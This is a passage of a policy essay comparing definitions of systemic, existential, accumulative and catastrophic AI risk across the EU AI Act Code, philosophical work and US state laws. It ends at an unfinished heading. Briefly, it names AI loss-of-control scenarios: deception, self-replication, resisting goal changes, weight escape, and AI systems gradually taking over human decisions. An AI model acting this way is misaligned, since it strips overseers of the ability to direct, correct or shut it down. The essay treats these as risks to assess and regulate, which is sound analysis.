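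The Code turns the interests named in Article 3(65) into five types of risk: to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. For each model, a company must list risks of these types. The examples to draw on cover a broad range, including major accidents, privacy, public mental health, concentration of power, the environment and animal welfare. The company then checks which of the listed risks are systemic.

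The Code requires a systemic risk to have three characteristics, which follow the definition. The risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, it must have a significant impact on the Union market, and that impact must be able to spread at scale across the value chain. Six more characteristics count towards treating a risk as systemic: it grows with capability, it grows with reach, it can occur quickly, it can set off other risks or a chain reaction, it is hard to reverse, or a few people can cause disproportionate damage. The Code therefore does not require a chain reaction, although most financial definitions of systemic risk centre on one.

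Companies must always assess four specified risks, whatever else they find:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risk** is the risk that a model enables attacks or accidents with such materials. It includes making an attack significantly easier for malicious people, or significantly more damaging.

- **Loss of control** is the risk that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Possible sources include deception, self-replication and resistance to having its goals changed.

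- **Cyber offence** is the risk that a model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure. Automated discovery of security flaws is one of the ways this could happen.

- **Harmful manipulation** is the risk that a model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations, or of people who make high-stakes decisions. The means are persuasion, deception or messages tailored to each person.

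The Code lists these four risks, so a company cannot argue that the Act exempts biological weapons from assessment because a pathogen does not spread along a value chain. For a risk that is not on the list, such as mass unemployment, the company must first decide whether the three essential characteristics are present.

Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) lists cybersecurity, harmful manipulation, loss of human control and threats to fundamental rights, a slightly different set of risks from the one in the Commission's announcement. Risks to fundamental rights are one of the Code's five types of risk but not one of its four specified risks, so a company that follows the Code has more room to leave them out than the announcement suggests.

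### Who decides what is acceptable

After identifying a risk, the company estimates its probability and severity. Under the Code of Practice, it can express the estimate as a number, a range or a label such as "moderate". The company must then define measurable tiers of risk, based mainly on what the model can do. At least one tier must lie beyond the model's present abilities. For cyber offence, a company might set one tier at finding flaws in small programs and a higher one at breaking into well-protected networks without human help. The company must also state which safeguards each tier requires.

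The company also needs a safety margin, because tests may not reveal everything a model can do and users may find ways around the safeguards. It may go ahead with developing, selling or using the model only if it judges the risks acceptable, individually and together. Otherwise, it must add safeguards, restrict or withdraw the model, and assess it again.

The Code leaves each company to propose its own criteria for acceptable risk and justify them to the AI Office, so two companies could follow the procedure and still reach different decisions about equally dangerous models. Regulators can still challenge a company's justification, and the company must submit its report on a model by the time the model goes on the market, or shortly afterwards if the Office agrees.

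The Code's rules on protecting a model from theft also depend on what other developers have already released. A company is exempt from them if the public can already download a more capable model. The exemption is based on marginal risk, since stealing the weaker model would give an attacker little that was not already available. This makes sense for each model taken alone, but one careless release can lower the required security for many other companies.

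### Serious incidents

A serious incident has already done harm or caused a serious breach, unlike a systemic risk, which may never materialise. A single death can qualify as a serious incident. The Code sets deadlines for a first report to the AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities. These deadlines run from when the company learns that its model was involved, directly or indirectly.

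| What the model's involvement led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft or escape of the model's weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

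Weights are the learned numbers that make up a model, so anyone who copies them has the model. The deadline for reporting a power cut that kills nobody is eight days shorter than the deadline for reporting a death, so the deadlines do not rank the harms by severity. This is plausibly because failures in infrastructure and computer networks may still be spreading when the company reports them. The company can report a reasonable suspicion before it has established the cause. It must send updates on an unresolved case at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

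Model developers have had duties under the Act since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models and order corrections under Articles 91 to 93, and impose fines under Article 101 (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), a fine can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, and the Commission can restrict a model's access to the market.

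The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* notes that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their special duties. By November, as *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported, the Commission had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had experienced, where the EU was affected and what they had changed in response.

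*The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a New York Times article reporting that it was unclear whether the Act could be enforced over the break-in at Hugging Face, because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. The Code's duties cover a model's whole life, including development before it reaches the market. A company that has signed the Code may therefore have promised to report an incident that the Act did not clearly require it to report. The AI Office had only about 40 people in its safety unit, which also limited how many such cases it could pursue.

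### The same words in the Digital Services Act

The EU had already used the term "systemic risk" in the Digital Services Act of 2022, which requires very large online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to assess the systemic risks of their services. The act does not define the term, but Article 34 lists four groups of risks: the spread of illegal content; harm to fundamental rights; harm to civic debate, elections and public security; and harm connected with gender-based violence, public health, minors or people's physical and mental well-being.

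The AI Act's definition draws more on this list than on banking. It names several of the same interests, and its phrase about actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects is nearly identical to one in Article 34. The Digital Services Act applies to platforms based on their number of users, while the AI Act applies to models based mainly on their capability, so a powerful model can pose systemic risks under the AI Act even if it has few users.

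ChatGPT now falls under both the Digital Services Act and the AI Act, because the Commission has designated it a very large online search engine. Lena-Maria Böswald, a policy researcher whose analysis Uuk summarises, would make the Digital Services Act the main law for risks from the chatbot's design and use, including risks to elections and minors. The AI Act is still necessary for the underlying model, because the Digital Services Act does not regulate how developers build or train models. If ChatGPT misled voters, regulators would first ask how the service presents and limits its answers under the Digital Services Act, and whether the model's capacity for persuasion makes large-scale manipulation possible under the AI Act. Böswald wants the Commission's two enforcement teams to share a single risk matrix, so that neither team overlooks a problem by leaving it to the other.

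### Is the definition circular?

Carey calls the definition of high-impact capabilities recursive, because it measures models against other models. In Carey's view, the category therefore keeps shifting, and regulators can apply it only by looking back at existing models. The Act also leaves much of the content of "systemic risk" to the Code, which AI companies helped to write. Carey expects these companies to favour risks that they can measure with technical tests, and saw evidence of this in a draft that moved fundamental rights to a list of optional considerations. The final Code restored fundamental rights as one of the five types of risk but left them out of the four specified risks, so the objection still applies, though less strongly.

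The definition is relative but not circular, because regulators can compile a list of the most advanced models on any given day. However, a model's place on that list does not show how dangerous it is. The most advanced models would still have "high-impact capabilities" if every model were harmless, and most models would lack them even if every model were dangerous.

In Chair AI Regulation's *Fitting “Systemic Risks” into a Taxonomy in the EU CoP*, the legal researcher Karathanasis (2025) is more concerned with the wording. "High-impact" capabilities and "significant impact" on the market sound alike but refer to different things. The text also allows two readings, which differ over where the risk comes from and how far its effects must extend. Karathanasis asks whether companies will exploit this ambiguity. A provider could concede that a risk is significant but argue that it isn't systemic,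 or that it doesn't fit any of the Code's categories. The paper does not document a case of a provider doing so.

Khutsishvili adds that the Act treats systemic risk as a settled concept, although researchers still dispute it, and that it avoids deeper questions such as alignment, the problem of making a model's aims match human intentions. The second criticism is overstated, because Recital 110 mentions problems of control "relating to alignment with human intent" and the Code lists misalignment as a possible source of systemic risk.

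Defenders of the definition can answer that its looseness is deliberate. Lawmakers in 2024 did not know what models could do in 2026, and a closed list would have missed anything they did not foresee. Recital 111 provides for the threshold to change over time. For the same reason, companies are to interpret the Code's rules in light of their purpose.

One of Carey's own examples supports this side. The EU once followed the scientific advice of the time and regulated the mesh size of fishing nets so that small fish could escape. Scientists later questioned the policy, because catching only the large fish left a stock less likely to produce large offspring. Carey uses the example to show how law can turn uncertain science into a firm rule, but it also shows why a legislator might avoid writing today's science into a definition.

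But flexibility has a drawback now that the Commission can impose fines, because a company may learn only afterwards that it should have assessed a particular risk. Most companies can tell from the compute threshold whether they are covered, and from the list of four risks where to begin. The uncertainty is greatest for the remaining risks, such as discrimination or damage to the economy, and a company also has the most to gain there from a narrow reading.

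### Thirteen kinds of systemic risk

*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) uses a systematic review, a literature search that follows fixed rules, to specify what systemic risk covers. It draws on 86 documents selected from 1,781 and identifies 13 categories of systemic risk and 50 contributing sources. The categories include environmental harm, structural discrimination, governance failures and loss of control.

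The review uses the AI Act's term "systemic risk" but defines it more broadly, as a large-scale threat that can affect entire societies or economies. It does not require a link to the most advanced capabilities or to the EU market. Some of its categories may therefore include risks that the Act would exclude, such as discrimination by an older model that many employers use.

Because the taxonomy comes from a review of existing research, its count of 13 includes only risks that researchers have already described, some with little evidence behind them. The review does not estimate how likely each risk is. The taxonomy can still help a company that has to compile a list of risks under the Code notice any it has missed, especially outside the four specified risks.

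### The international safety report

The *International AI Safety Report*, which a large group of experts chaired by Bengio writes for governments, uses "systemic risk" in a third sense, to mean the broad effects on society of widespread AI use. Its first full edition appeared in January 2025 and its second in February 2026. Both sort risks by the route to harm, and systemic risks are the category that remains after malicious use and malfunctions.

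The 2025 edition of the international safety report listed six subjects under systemic risk: the labour market, the gap between countries in AI research, market concentration with its single points of failure, the environment, privacy and copyright. The 2026 edition lists two, the labour market and human autonomy. Among all these risks, only single points of failure closely resemble systemic risk in finance. The 2025 edition would have covered the ten hospitals that share one model under single points of failure.

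The table compares the Code of Practice with the 2026 edition.

| Harm | EU Code of Practice | International report, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Biological attack with a model's help | Systemic, always assessed | Malicious use |
| Large-scale cyberattack | Systemic, always assessed | Malicious use |
| Manipulation of large populations | Systemic, always assessed | Malicious use |
| Loss of control | Systemic, always assessed | Malfunction |
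| Widespread job losses | Systemic only if the three essential characteristics are present | Systemic |
| Loss of human autonomy | Systemic only if the three essential characteristics are present | Systemic |

The four risks that a European provider must always assess do not overlap with the two subjects that the international report treats as systemic. Bengio also chaired one of the working groups that drafted the Code, so the mismatch does not come from two groups of experts ignoring each other.

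The purposes of the two documents help explain how each treats systemic risk. The AI Act places duties on the provider of each model, so it works best for risks that the provider can test and reduce. A provider can test whether its model helps someone make a pathogen, and can make it refuse. But it cannot find out before release how many jobs will disappear once thousands of employers adopt that model and its competitors, and changing one model would do little to prevent those losses. The international report is not limited to risks that a provider can reduce, because it is written for governments, which can also respond with taxes, schools or labour law.

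An official who read only the international safety report's chapter on systemic risks, and used it as a guide to the European legal duty on systemic risk, would prepare for unemployment but leave out biological weapons.

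## Existential, global catastrophic and accumulative risk

Philosophers were classifying the worst disasters that could befall humanity at least two decades before the AI Act. Their terms depend on how many people a disaster would affect, how badly, and whether humanity could recover, not on a market, a value chain or how a model ranks against others.

### Existential risk

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) classifies risks by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity. A risk is "endurable" if people could recover or cope, and "terminal" if it would kill them or cripple them for good. Among personal risks, a stolen car is endurable and a fatal crash is terminal. Among local risks, a recession in one country is endurable and a genocide is terminal. The thinning of the ozone layer is global but endurable. Existential risks are global and terminal, meaning that a bad outcome would wipe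 out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

Many horrors are not existential. Bostrom counts a Nazi-style empire that lasts ten years as endurable, because humanity could eventually recover. A nuclear war between India and Pakistan is not existential either. But a risk can be existential even if the disaster later turns out to have been impossible. Before the first atomic explosion, some people feared that it would ignite the atmosphere. Bostrom considers this a real existential risk at the time, because nobody could yet be sure it wouldn't happen.

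*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) revised the definition to cover "premature" extinction and the loss of potential for "desirable" development. To explain why permanence matters so much, the paper uses the philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison of peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people and one that kills everybody. Parfit saw the biggest difference between the two wars, because only the second would end a history that could run for another billion years. Most people see the biggest difference between peace and the first war.

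Bostrom calculates that if a billion people can live on Earth at any one time for a billion years, and each lives for about a century, the future holds 10⁹ × 10⁹ ÷ 10², or 10¹⁶, lives. Lowering the probability of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point (10⁻⁸) would then save an expected 10⁸ (a hundred million) lives. This argument depends on two assumptions, that the value of lives adds up and that a life in the distant future counts as much as one today. A reader who rejects either can still consider extinction terrible, but has less reason to rank it so far above a war that kills 99 percent of people.

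The 2013 paper also counts "permanent stagnation" as an existential catastrophe. In this scenario, humanity survives but never gets near the technology it could have had, so even a world that stayed slightly richer than ours forever would qualify.

*The precipice* (Ord, 2020) has a simpler scheme. It defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential" (quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity?*). This can take the form of extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, or an inescapable dystopia.

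Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, discusses whether to define existential catastrophe by lost potential or by lost expected value. Suppose a war leaves humanity with a one-in-a-million chance of a good future. Humanity keeps its potential, because a good future is still possible, but loses almost all of the expected value. Under a strict definition by potential, the war would not be an existential catastrophe, even though it would be nearly as bad as one.

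### Global catastrophic, extreme and societal-scale risk

"Global catastrophic risk" has a lower threshold than existential risk and does not require permanent harm. Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, who edited a book on the subject in 2008, use the term loosely for a risk of serious damage to human well-being on a global scale. A disaster that killed 10,000 people or cost $10 billion would not qualify. One that killed 10 million or cost $10 trillion would, even if some region escaped unharmed. They deliberately leave the thousandfold range in between vague. An engineered pathogen that killed 10,000 people would therefore meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm but would not be a global catastrophe by Bostrom and Ćirković's standard.

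The term also appears in American law. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 requires national disaster planning to account for risks to civilisation.

"Extreme risk" is common among researchers who test models for dangerous capabilities, such as Toby Shevlane and colleagues in a 2023 paper. Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell used "societal-scale risk" in their 2023 taxonomy. That term also appears in the one-sentence statement that leading AI scientists and company heads signed in May 2023, which calls for action on extinction "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The word "other" implies that extinction is also a societal-scale risk, so the term in the statement covers everything from a bad pandemic to human extinction.

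Many writers don't distinguish between these terms. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, find that a 2023 article by Yoshua Bengio seems to use "catastrophic risk", "extreme risk" and "existential threat" as synonyms. Critics of the idea that AI poses an existential risk use the terms just as loosely. Swoboda and colleagues propose using "existential risk" mainly to mean extinction, because most of the public debate is about extinction.

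### A plague and a handover

The proposal would be tidy, but it has a drawback, which two hypothetical disasters illustrate. In the first, the plague, an engineered virus kills six billion of the world's eight billion people. The survivors keep their books, seeds and tools, and rebuild within three centuries. In the second, the handover, AI systems gradually take over every important decision. Nobody dies and incomes rise, but people can never regain control of those decisions.

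| Term | Where it starts | The plague | The handover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Societal-scale risk | No fixed figure; pandemics and nuclear war are examples | Yes | Probably |
| Extreme risk | Varies by author | Yes | Depends on the author |
| Global catastrophic risk | Above 10,000 deaths or $10 billion, and certainly by 10 million or $10 trillion | Yes | Unclear, since nobody dies or loses money |
| Existential risk (Bostrom, Ord) | Permanent loss of most of humanity's potential | No | Yes, if the future loses most of its value |
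| Existential risk (Swoboda and colleagues) | Extinction | No | No |

The plague is one of the worst events imaginable, but it is not existential. The handover may be existential even though it involves no event that would be reported as a disaster. Its classification also depends on a value judgement. Someone who values self-government will regard the handover as a catastrophe, but someone who thinks a comfortable life is most of what matters may not.

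Estimating severity and permanence separately is useful. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) does this with the formula *p* × (1 − *Q*), where *p* is the probability of a catastrophe and *Q* is the probability that such a catastrophe would stop short of being existential. If *p* is 10 percent and *Q* is 98 percent, the probability of an existential outcome by this route is 0.2 percent. Two forecasters who quote "one in ten" and "one in five hundred" may therefore agree, if the first means any catastrophe and the second means an existential one. The formula is an identity and supplies no estimates. It also leaves out the handover, where no catastrophe comes first, so a forecaster has to add that probability separately.

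Surveys often combine extinction and permanent disempowerment in a single question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a questionnaire at a Harvard talk that asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Someone who answers "20 percent" may be thinking only of disempowerment.

Defining existential risk by permanence also has a practical drawback. Officials can count the dead within weeks of a disaster, but they can only predict whether humanity will recover. The term is therefore more useful for setting priorities than for deciding when a company must report an incident.

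### Many small harms

None of these definitions gives a speed. Most stories about AI and extinction are sudden, however, and Ord writes of "a single decisive event". The philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the decisive view and sets beside it an accumulative one, in which many lesser harms wear society down until something tips it over. The argument has five steps:

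1. AI systems cause many separate harms, none of which threatens civilisation by itself. Kasirzadeh's examples are manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and loss of trust, economic destabilisation, and infringement of rights.

2. The economy, politics and the military depend on one another, so damage to one reaches the others, and the harms make each other worse.

3. Each harm uses up some of society's capacity to correct itself.

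4. Past some threshold, a shock that a healthy society would have absorbed sets off a chain of failures.

5. In a world as closely connected as ours, the failures can spread everywhere and leave humanity unable to recover.

If all five hold, AI could cause an existential catastrophe without anybody building a superintelligent machine.

To illustrate the middle steps with invented numbers, suppose a society can absorb a shock of size 10. Each year AI-related harms reduce that capacity by 2, and courts, schools and newspapers restore 1. After eight years the capacity is down to 2, and the society collapses under a shock of size 3, which would once have caused only brief disruption. If repairs had also come to 2 a year, the capacity would have stayed at 10, so the argument depends on whether repair keeps up with damage.

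Kasirzadeh illustrates the argument with a story set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 percent own over 70 percent of the world's wealth. People can no longer tell real documents from fakes. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and governments that no longer trust each other, or their own citizens, fail to coordinate a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

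The attack in this story resembles a decisive event, except that it would have been survivable twenty years earlier. A government that prepared only for the attack would therefore miss most of the cause.

The last step is the hardest to defend. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that civilisations have collapsed before and humanity has survived and recovered, but replies that earlier civilisations were far less interconnected and that COVID-19 showed how quickly a local crisis can now become global. COVID-19 is evidence about how crises spread, but weak evidence about whether people recover from them, and most economies did recover from the pandemic. Bostrom's 2013 paper notes that anyone who predicts a permanent collapse has to explain why nobody would rebuild, and the 2040 story doesn't really explain this. Kasirzadeh also mentions a weaker version, accumulative *catastrophic* risk, which is much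 easier to accept because it needs only the first four steps and a great deal of damage.

In 2002, Bostrom had already described a class of existential risks called "whimpers", in which an advanced civilisation slowly and irrevocably loses what we value. Kasirzadeh's contribution is to connect this kind of gradual loss to harms that AI ethicists already study, such as disinformation and surveillance.

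### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could gradually lose control of their civilisation without a collapse and without any AI system plotting to take over.

Kulveit and colleagues begin their argument with a cup of coffee. Farmers, drivers and baristas supply it because customers can pay, and customers can pay mostly because they do useful work themselves. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy, and labour's share of income has stayed near 60 percent for over a century. The economy serves people reasonably well partly because they steer it on purpose, through strikes, boycotts and votes, and partly because it can't run without them. Kulveit and colleagues think the same is true of states, which need taxpayers and soldiers, and of culture, which needs human authors and audiences.

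If AI systems do the work better and more cheaply, institutions no longer depend on human workers. Strikes stop being effective, and wages are no longer the main way people get money. A state funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to please its citizens. AI systems may also act on existing bad incentives, such as profit from a harmful product, more effectively than people did. Eventually people can no longer command resources or influence what happens.

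Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons why people might not stop a gradual loss of control to AI. The first is that a company or country that keeps people in charge may lose to a competitor that doesn't. The second is that a remedy in one area can weaken people's position in another. For example, if a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, it solves the immediate problem of poverty, but citizens now depend on the state for their living while the state no longer depends on them for revenue. They then have less bargaining power if they object to how the state treats them.

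Disempowerment could be *relative*, where people may be richer than today but control a shrinking share of the economy, or *absolute*, where they can no longer afford land, energy or food because AI systems outbid them. Only the absolute form would kill people, but Kulveit and colleagues regard even the relative form as an enormous loss of human potential. The relative form would not be existential under the extinction-only definition that Swoboda and colleagues prefer.

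The argument depends on whether states and markets serve people only as long as they need them. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which live on income such as oil money and tend to be less responsive to their citizens. Norway is a counterexample. It was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so good institutions can survive at least some loss of dependence on citizens. But Norway still needs Norwegians to run its hospitals, police and army. The claim is hard to test because no country has yet tried to do without people in these jobs.

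### Resistance, causes and the limits of the category

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both accounts describe societies that move towards disaster without resisting. The accounts include feedback that makes each problem worse but omit feedback that would slow it down, such as protest, regulation or a change in public attitudes. Jedlička expects serious social conflict over AI, perhaps well before the technology reaches the level people fear.

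This is partly unfair, because Kasirzadeh's diagram of the accumulative route includes local recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance at some length before concluding that it would probably fail. But neither account estimates how strong the resistance would be. In the invented society above, stronger resistance would mean repairs of 2 a year rather than 1. Conflict is not necessarily a repair either, since a violent struggle over AI could itself be the shock.

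Another worry is that nobody could trace the causes of an accumulative catastrophe. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that such a model is too complex to be useful, and replies that because the complexity is real, regulators should track how harms combine and look for early warnings. This is a good reason to try, though it does not show that the tracking would work. Kasirzadeh leaves the value of the critical thresholds to other research and lists early warning signals among the open questions. Kasirzadeh also draws a comparison with climate change, but the harms from AI are harder to add up. Scientists can total the emissions from millions of chimneys because they can measure them all in tonnes, while lost jobs, faked videos and distrust of courts have no common unit.

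Kulveit and colleagues suggest some partial measures, including AI's share of the economy and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. These might show that human influence is shrinking, but not who is responsible.

Responsibility is hard to assign even with perfect information. Suppose nine companies each sell a product that weakens public trust a little, and any eight of the products are enough to cause a collapse. Each company can truthfully say that the collapse would have happened without its product, so all nine would pass a test of marginal risk applied to one company at a time. A regulator would have to assess the products together, or limit the total harm and divide that allowance among the companies.

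A sceptic might also object that almost any social grievance can qualify as accumulative risk, since biased hiring software, addictive apps and ugly AI-generated pictures could all be said to weaken society in some way. Kasirzadeh replies in a footnote that not all social risks have existential implications and that the 2040 story uses only those that could have significant systemic impact. This restriction is sensible but hard to apply without a threshold. A stricter test would require showing which system the harm weakens, how the damage reaches other systems, and why people could not repair it. Biased hiring software might qualify if it led large groups to give up on courts and elections, while ugly pictures probably wouldn't.

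A harm can be important without being existential. An unfair rejection is wrong even if it does not endanger civilisation. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues against a sharp disciplinary boundary between existential and lesser risks. On that view, people do not need to call a harm existential to get safety researchers to work on it.

The meaning of "accumulative" is already widening. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) uses it for any risk that builds up through repeated interactions between people and AI, and treats such risk as something to study alongside existential risk, whereas Kasirzadeh treats it as a kind of existential risk. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) defines "gradual or accumulative loss of control" by a triggering event, as Kasirzadeh does, but illustrates it with people losing their jobs and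 livelihoods to AI, which is closer to Kulveit and colleagues' account. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists decisive and accumulative risks together under "systemic risks". Depending on the writer, the word can mean a slow harm, a slow route to sudden collapse, or a slow loss of control with no collapse.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Many critics object to the term "existential risk" because of its effect on politics. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes, urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". These critics argue that focusing on extinction draws attention away from bias, misinformation and lost privacy, and that it benefits technology companies, which would rather discuss hypothetical machines than their own products.

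Swoboda and colleagues examine the charge that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms. It is supposed to do so by increasing hype and investment, letting technology executives dominate the policy debate, and turning companies' public statements and politicians' proposals towards the future. Swoboda and colleagues agree that investment rose, with funding for generative AI growing nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. But they find no evidence that talk of extinction attracted the money, and think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the worry. More investment could also pay for work on present harms. Technology executives did sign the 2023 statement, but so did many academics and others who had no product to sell.

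*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested whether the public is distracted in this way. It reports three online survey experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 participants in all. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups would differ only in the topic they read about.

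The table gives the estimated effects of the existential headlines, with p-values in brackets, adjusted for the testing of many hypotheses at once. A low p-value means an effect this large would be unlikely to appear by chance.

| What participants rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 (under 0.01) | – | +0.25 (0.01) |
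| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 (under 0.01) | – | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried that AI could cause an existential disaster, by about a quarter of a point out of five. There was little sign that they also distracted people from immediate harms. Distraction should have lowered the ratings of those harms, but only the impact rating in Study 2 fell, and it did not fall again in the larger Study 3. In Study 1, concern about immediate harm rose. Across all groups in Study 3, participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

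Hoes and Gilardi found no *consistent* evidence of distraction, a more cautious conclusion than their title suggests. The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes further, concluding that the distraction claim "simply is not true". The experiments can't establish that much. They measured opinions after people had read a few headlines, not after years of news coverage, and much of the critics' complaint concerns institutions. A person can rate both kinds of risk highly, but a parliamentary committee has limited time, and hours spent on extinction are not available for issues such as hiring software. A study of that complaint would have to look at hearings, budgets and research grants.

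Some evidence suggests that existential risk is a poor theme for winning public attention. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them. Existential risk came last in every demographic group. The researchers want to build public pressure for AI regulation, so they measured what moves people to act rather than what they believe or understand. They hope that campaigns about everyday harms will produce rules that also reduce the extreme risks. If they are right, the charge that existential risk distracts from everyday harms is backwards, because campaigning about jobs may be the quickest way to get a law against extinction risk.

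Not all experts accept the contrast between slow and catastrophic harm. One respondent in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) said the top misconception about catastrophic risk from AI is that it comes from rogue AI and "not slow structural harms to society that accumulate". The public may find that view unfamiliar. In Hoes and Gilardi's data, answers about existential and immediate risks formed two separate clusters, so participants seem to have treated them as different subjects.

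None of these experiments tested what readers take "systemic", "catastrophic" or "existential" to mean. Hoes and Gilardi changed the news that people read, Trippenbach and colleagues changed the theme of the message, and the Harvard questionnaire was used to compare answers before and after a talk. A researcher testing the terms would have to describe the same event to everyone, change only the label, and ask readers how many people they thought had died and whether the survivors would recover.

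## Catastrophic risk in American state law

American state laws define catastrophic risk by numerical thresholds. Under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53), a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage to property, in one of three listed ways. New York and Illinois have since followed California. These thresholds are far below the scale of the global disasters that philosophers call catastrophic, but officials can check whether an incident has exceeded them.

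### From critical harm to catastrophic risk

Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote both SB 53 and the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), an earlier bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. SB 1047 used the term "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The term also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model acting with limited human oversight in a way that would be a crime for a person. It extended to "other grave harms" of comparable severity. The bill's definitions gave no figure for "mass casualties", so a court would have had to decide whether twenty deaths were enough.

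SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Newsom agreed that the state couldn't wait for a major catastrophe, but objected that the bill was not based on an empirical analysis of where AI was heading. He then convened a group of experts, and SB 53 follows their report of June 2025. It requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, but does not forbid them to release a model that poses such a risk.

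SB 53 originally had a higher casualty threshold. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing on 16 July, gives the threshold at that time as more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage to "rights in money or property". The harm could arise from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", and the listed dangers included a model that merely assisted in a cyberattack. By September the casualty threshold had fallen to 50, but the bill no longer included schemes, courses of conduct or assistance in a cyberattack.

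Halving the figure broadened the law, but most of the other late changes narrowed it. A second *SB 53* analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), for a hearing on 11 September, lists thirteen changes that narrowed Wiener's bill to address its opponents' concerns. These changes removed independent audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and limited several kinds of incident to those that caused actual harm. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to technology industry lobbying.

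New York followed a few months later. The New York State Senate's original RAISE Act used the term "critical harm", with a threshold of 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of damage. Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) compares this with California's wording. In March 2026 New York replaced the term with "catastrophic risk", and the two states now use the same definition, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*).

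Illinois followed in July 2026 with Senate Bill 315, also modeled on California's law. A separate Illinois General Assembly bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, still uses the older term "critical harm," with a threshold of 100 people.

| Text | Term | People killed or seriously injured | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California, vetoed) | Critical harm | "Mass casualties" | At least $500 million |
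| SB 53, July 2025 draft | Catastrophic risk | More than 100 | More than $1 billion |
| SB 53 as enacted | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 | More than $1 billion |
| RAISE Act, original | Critical harm | 100 or more | At least $1 billion |
| RAISE Act, amended | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 | More than $1 billion |
| Artificial Intelligence Safety Act (Illinois bill) | Critical harm | 100 or more | At least $1 billion |

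### The Californian definition, clause by clause

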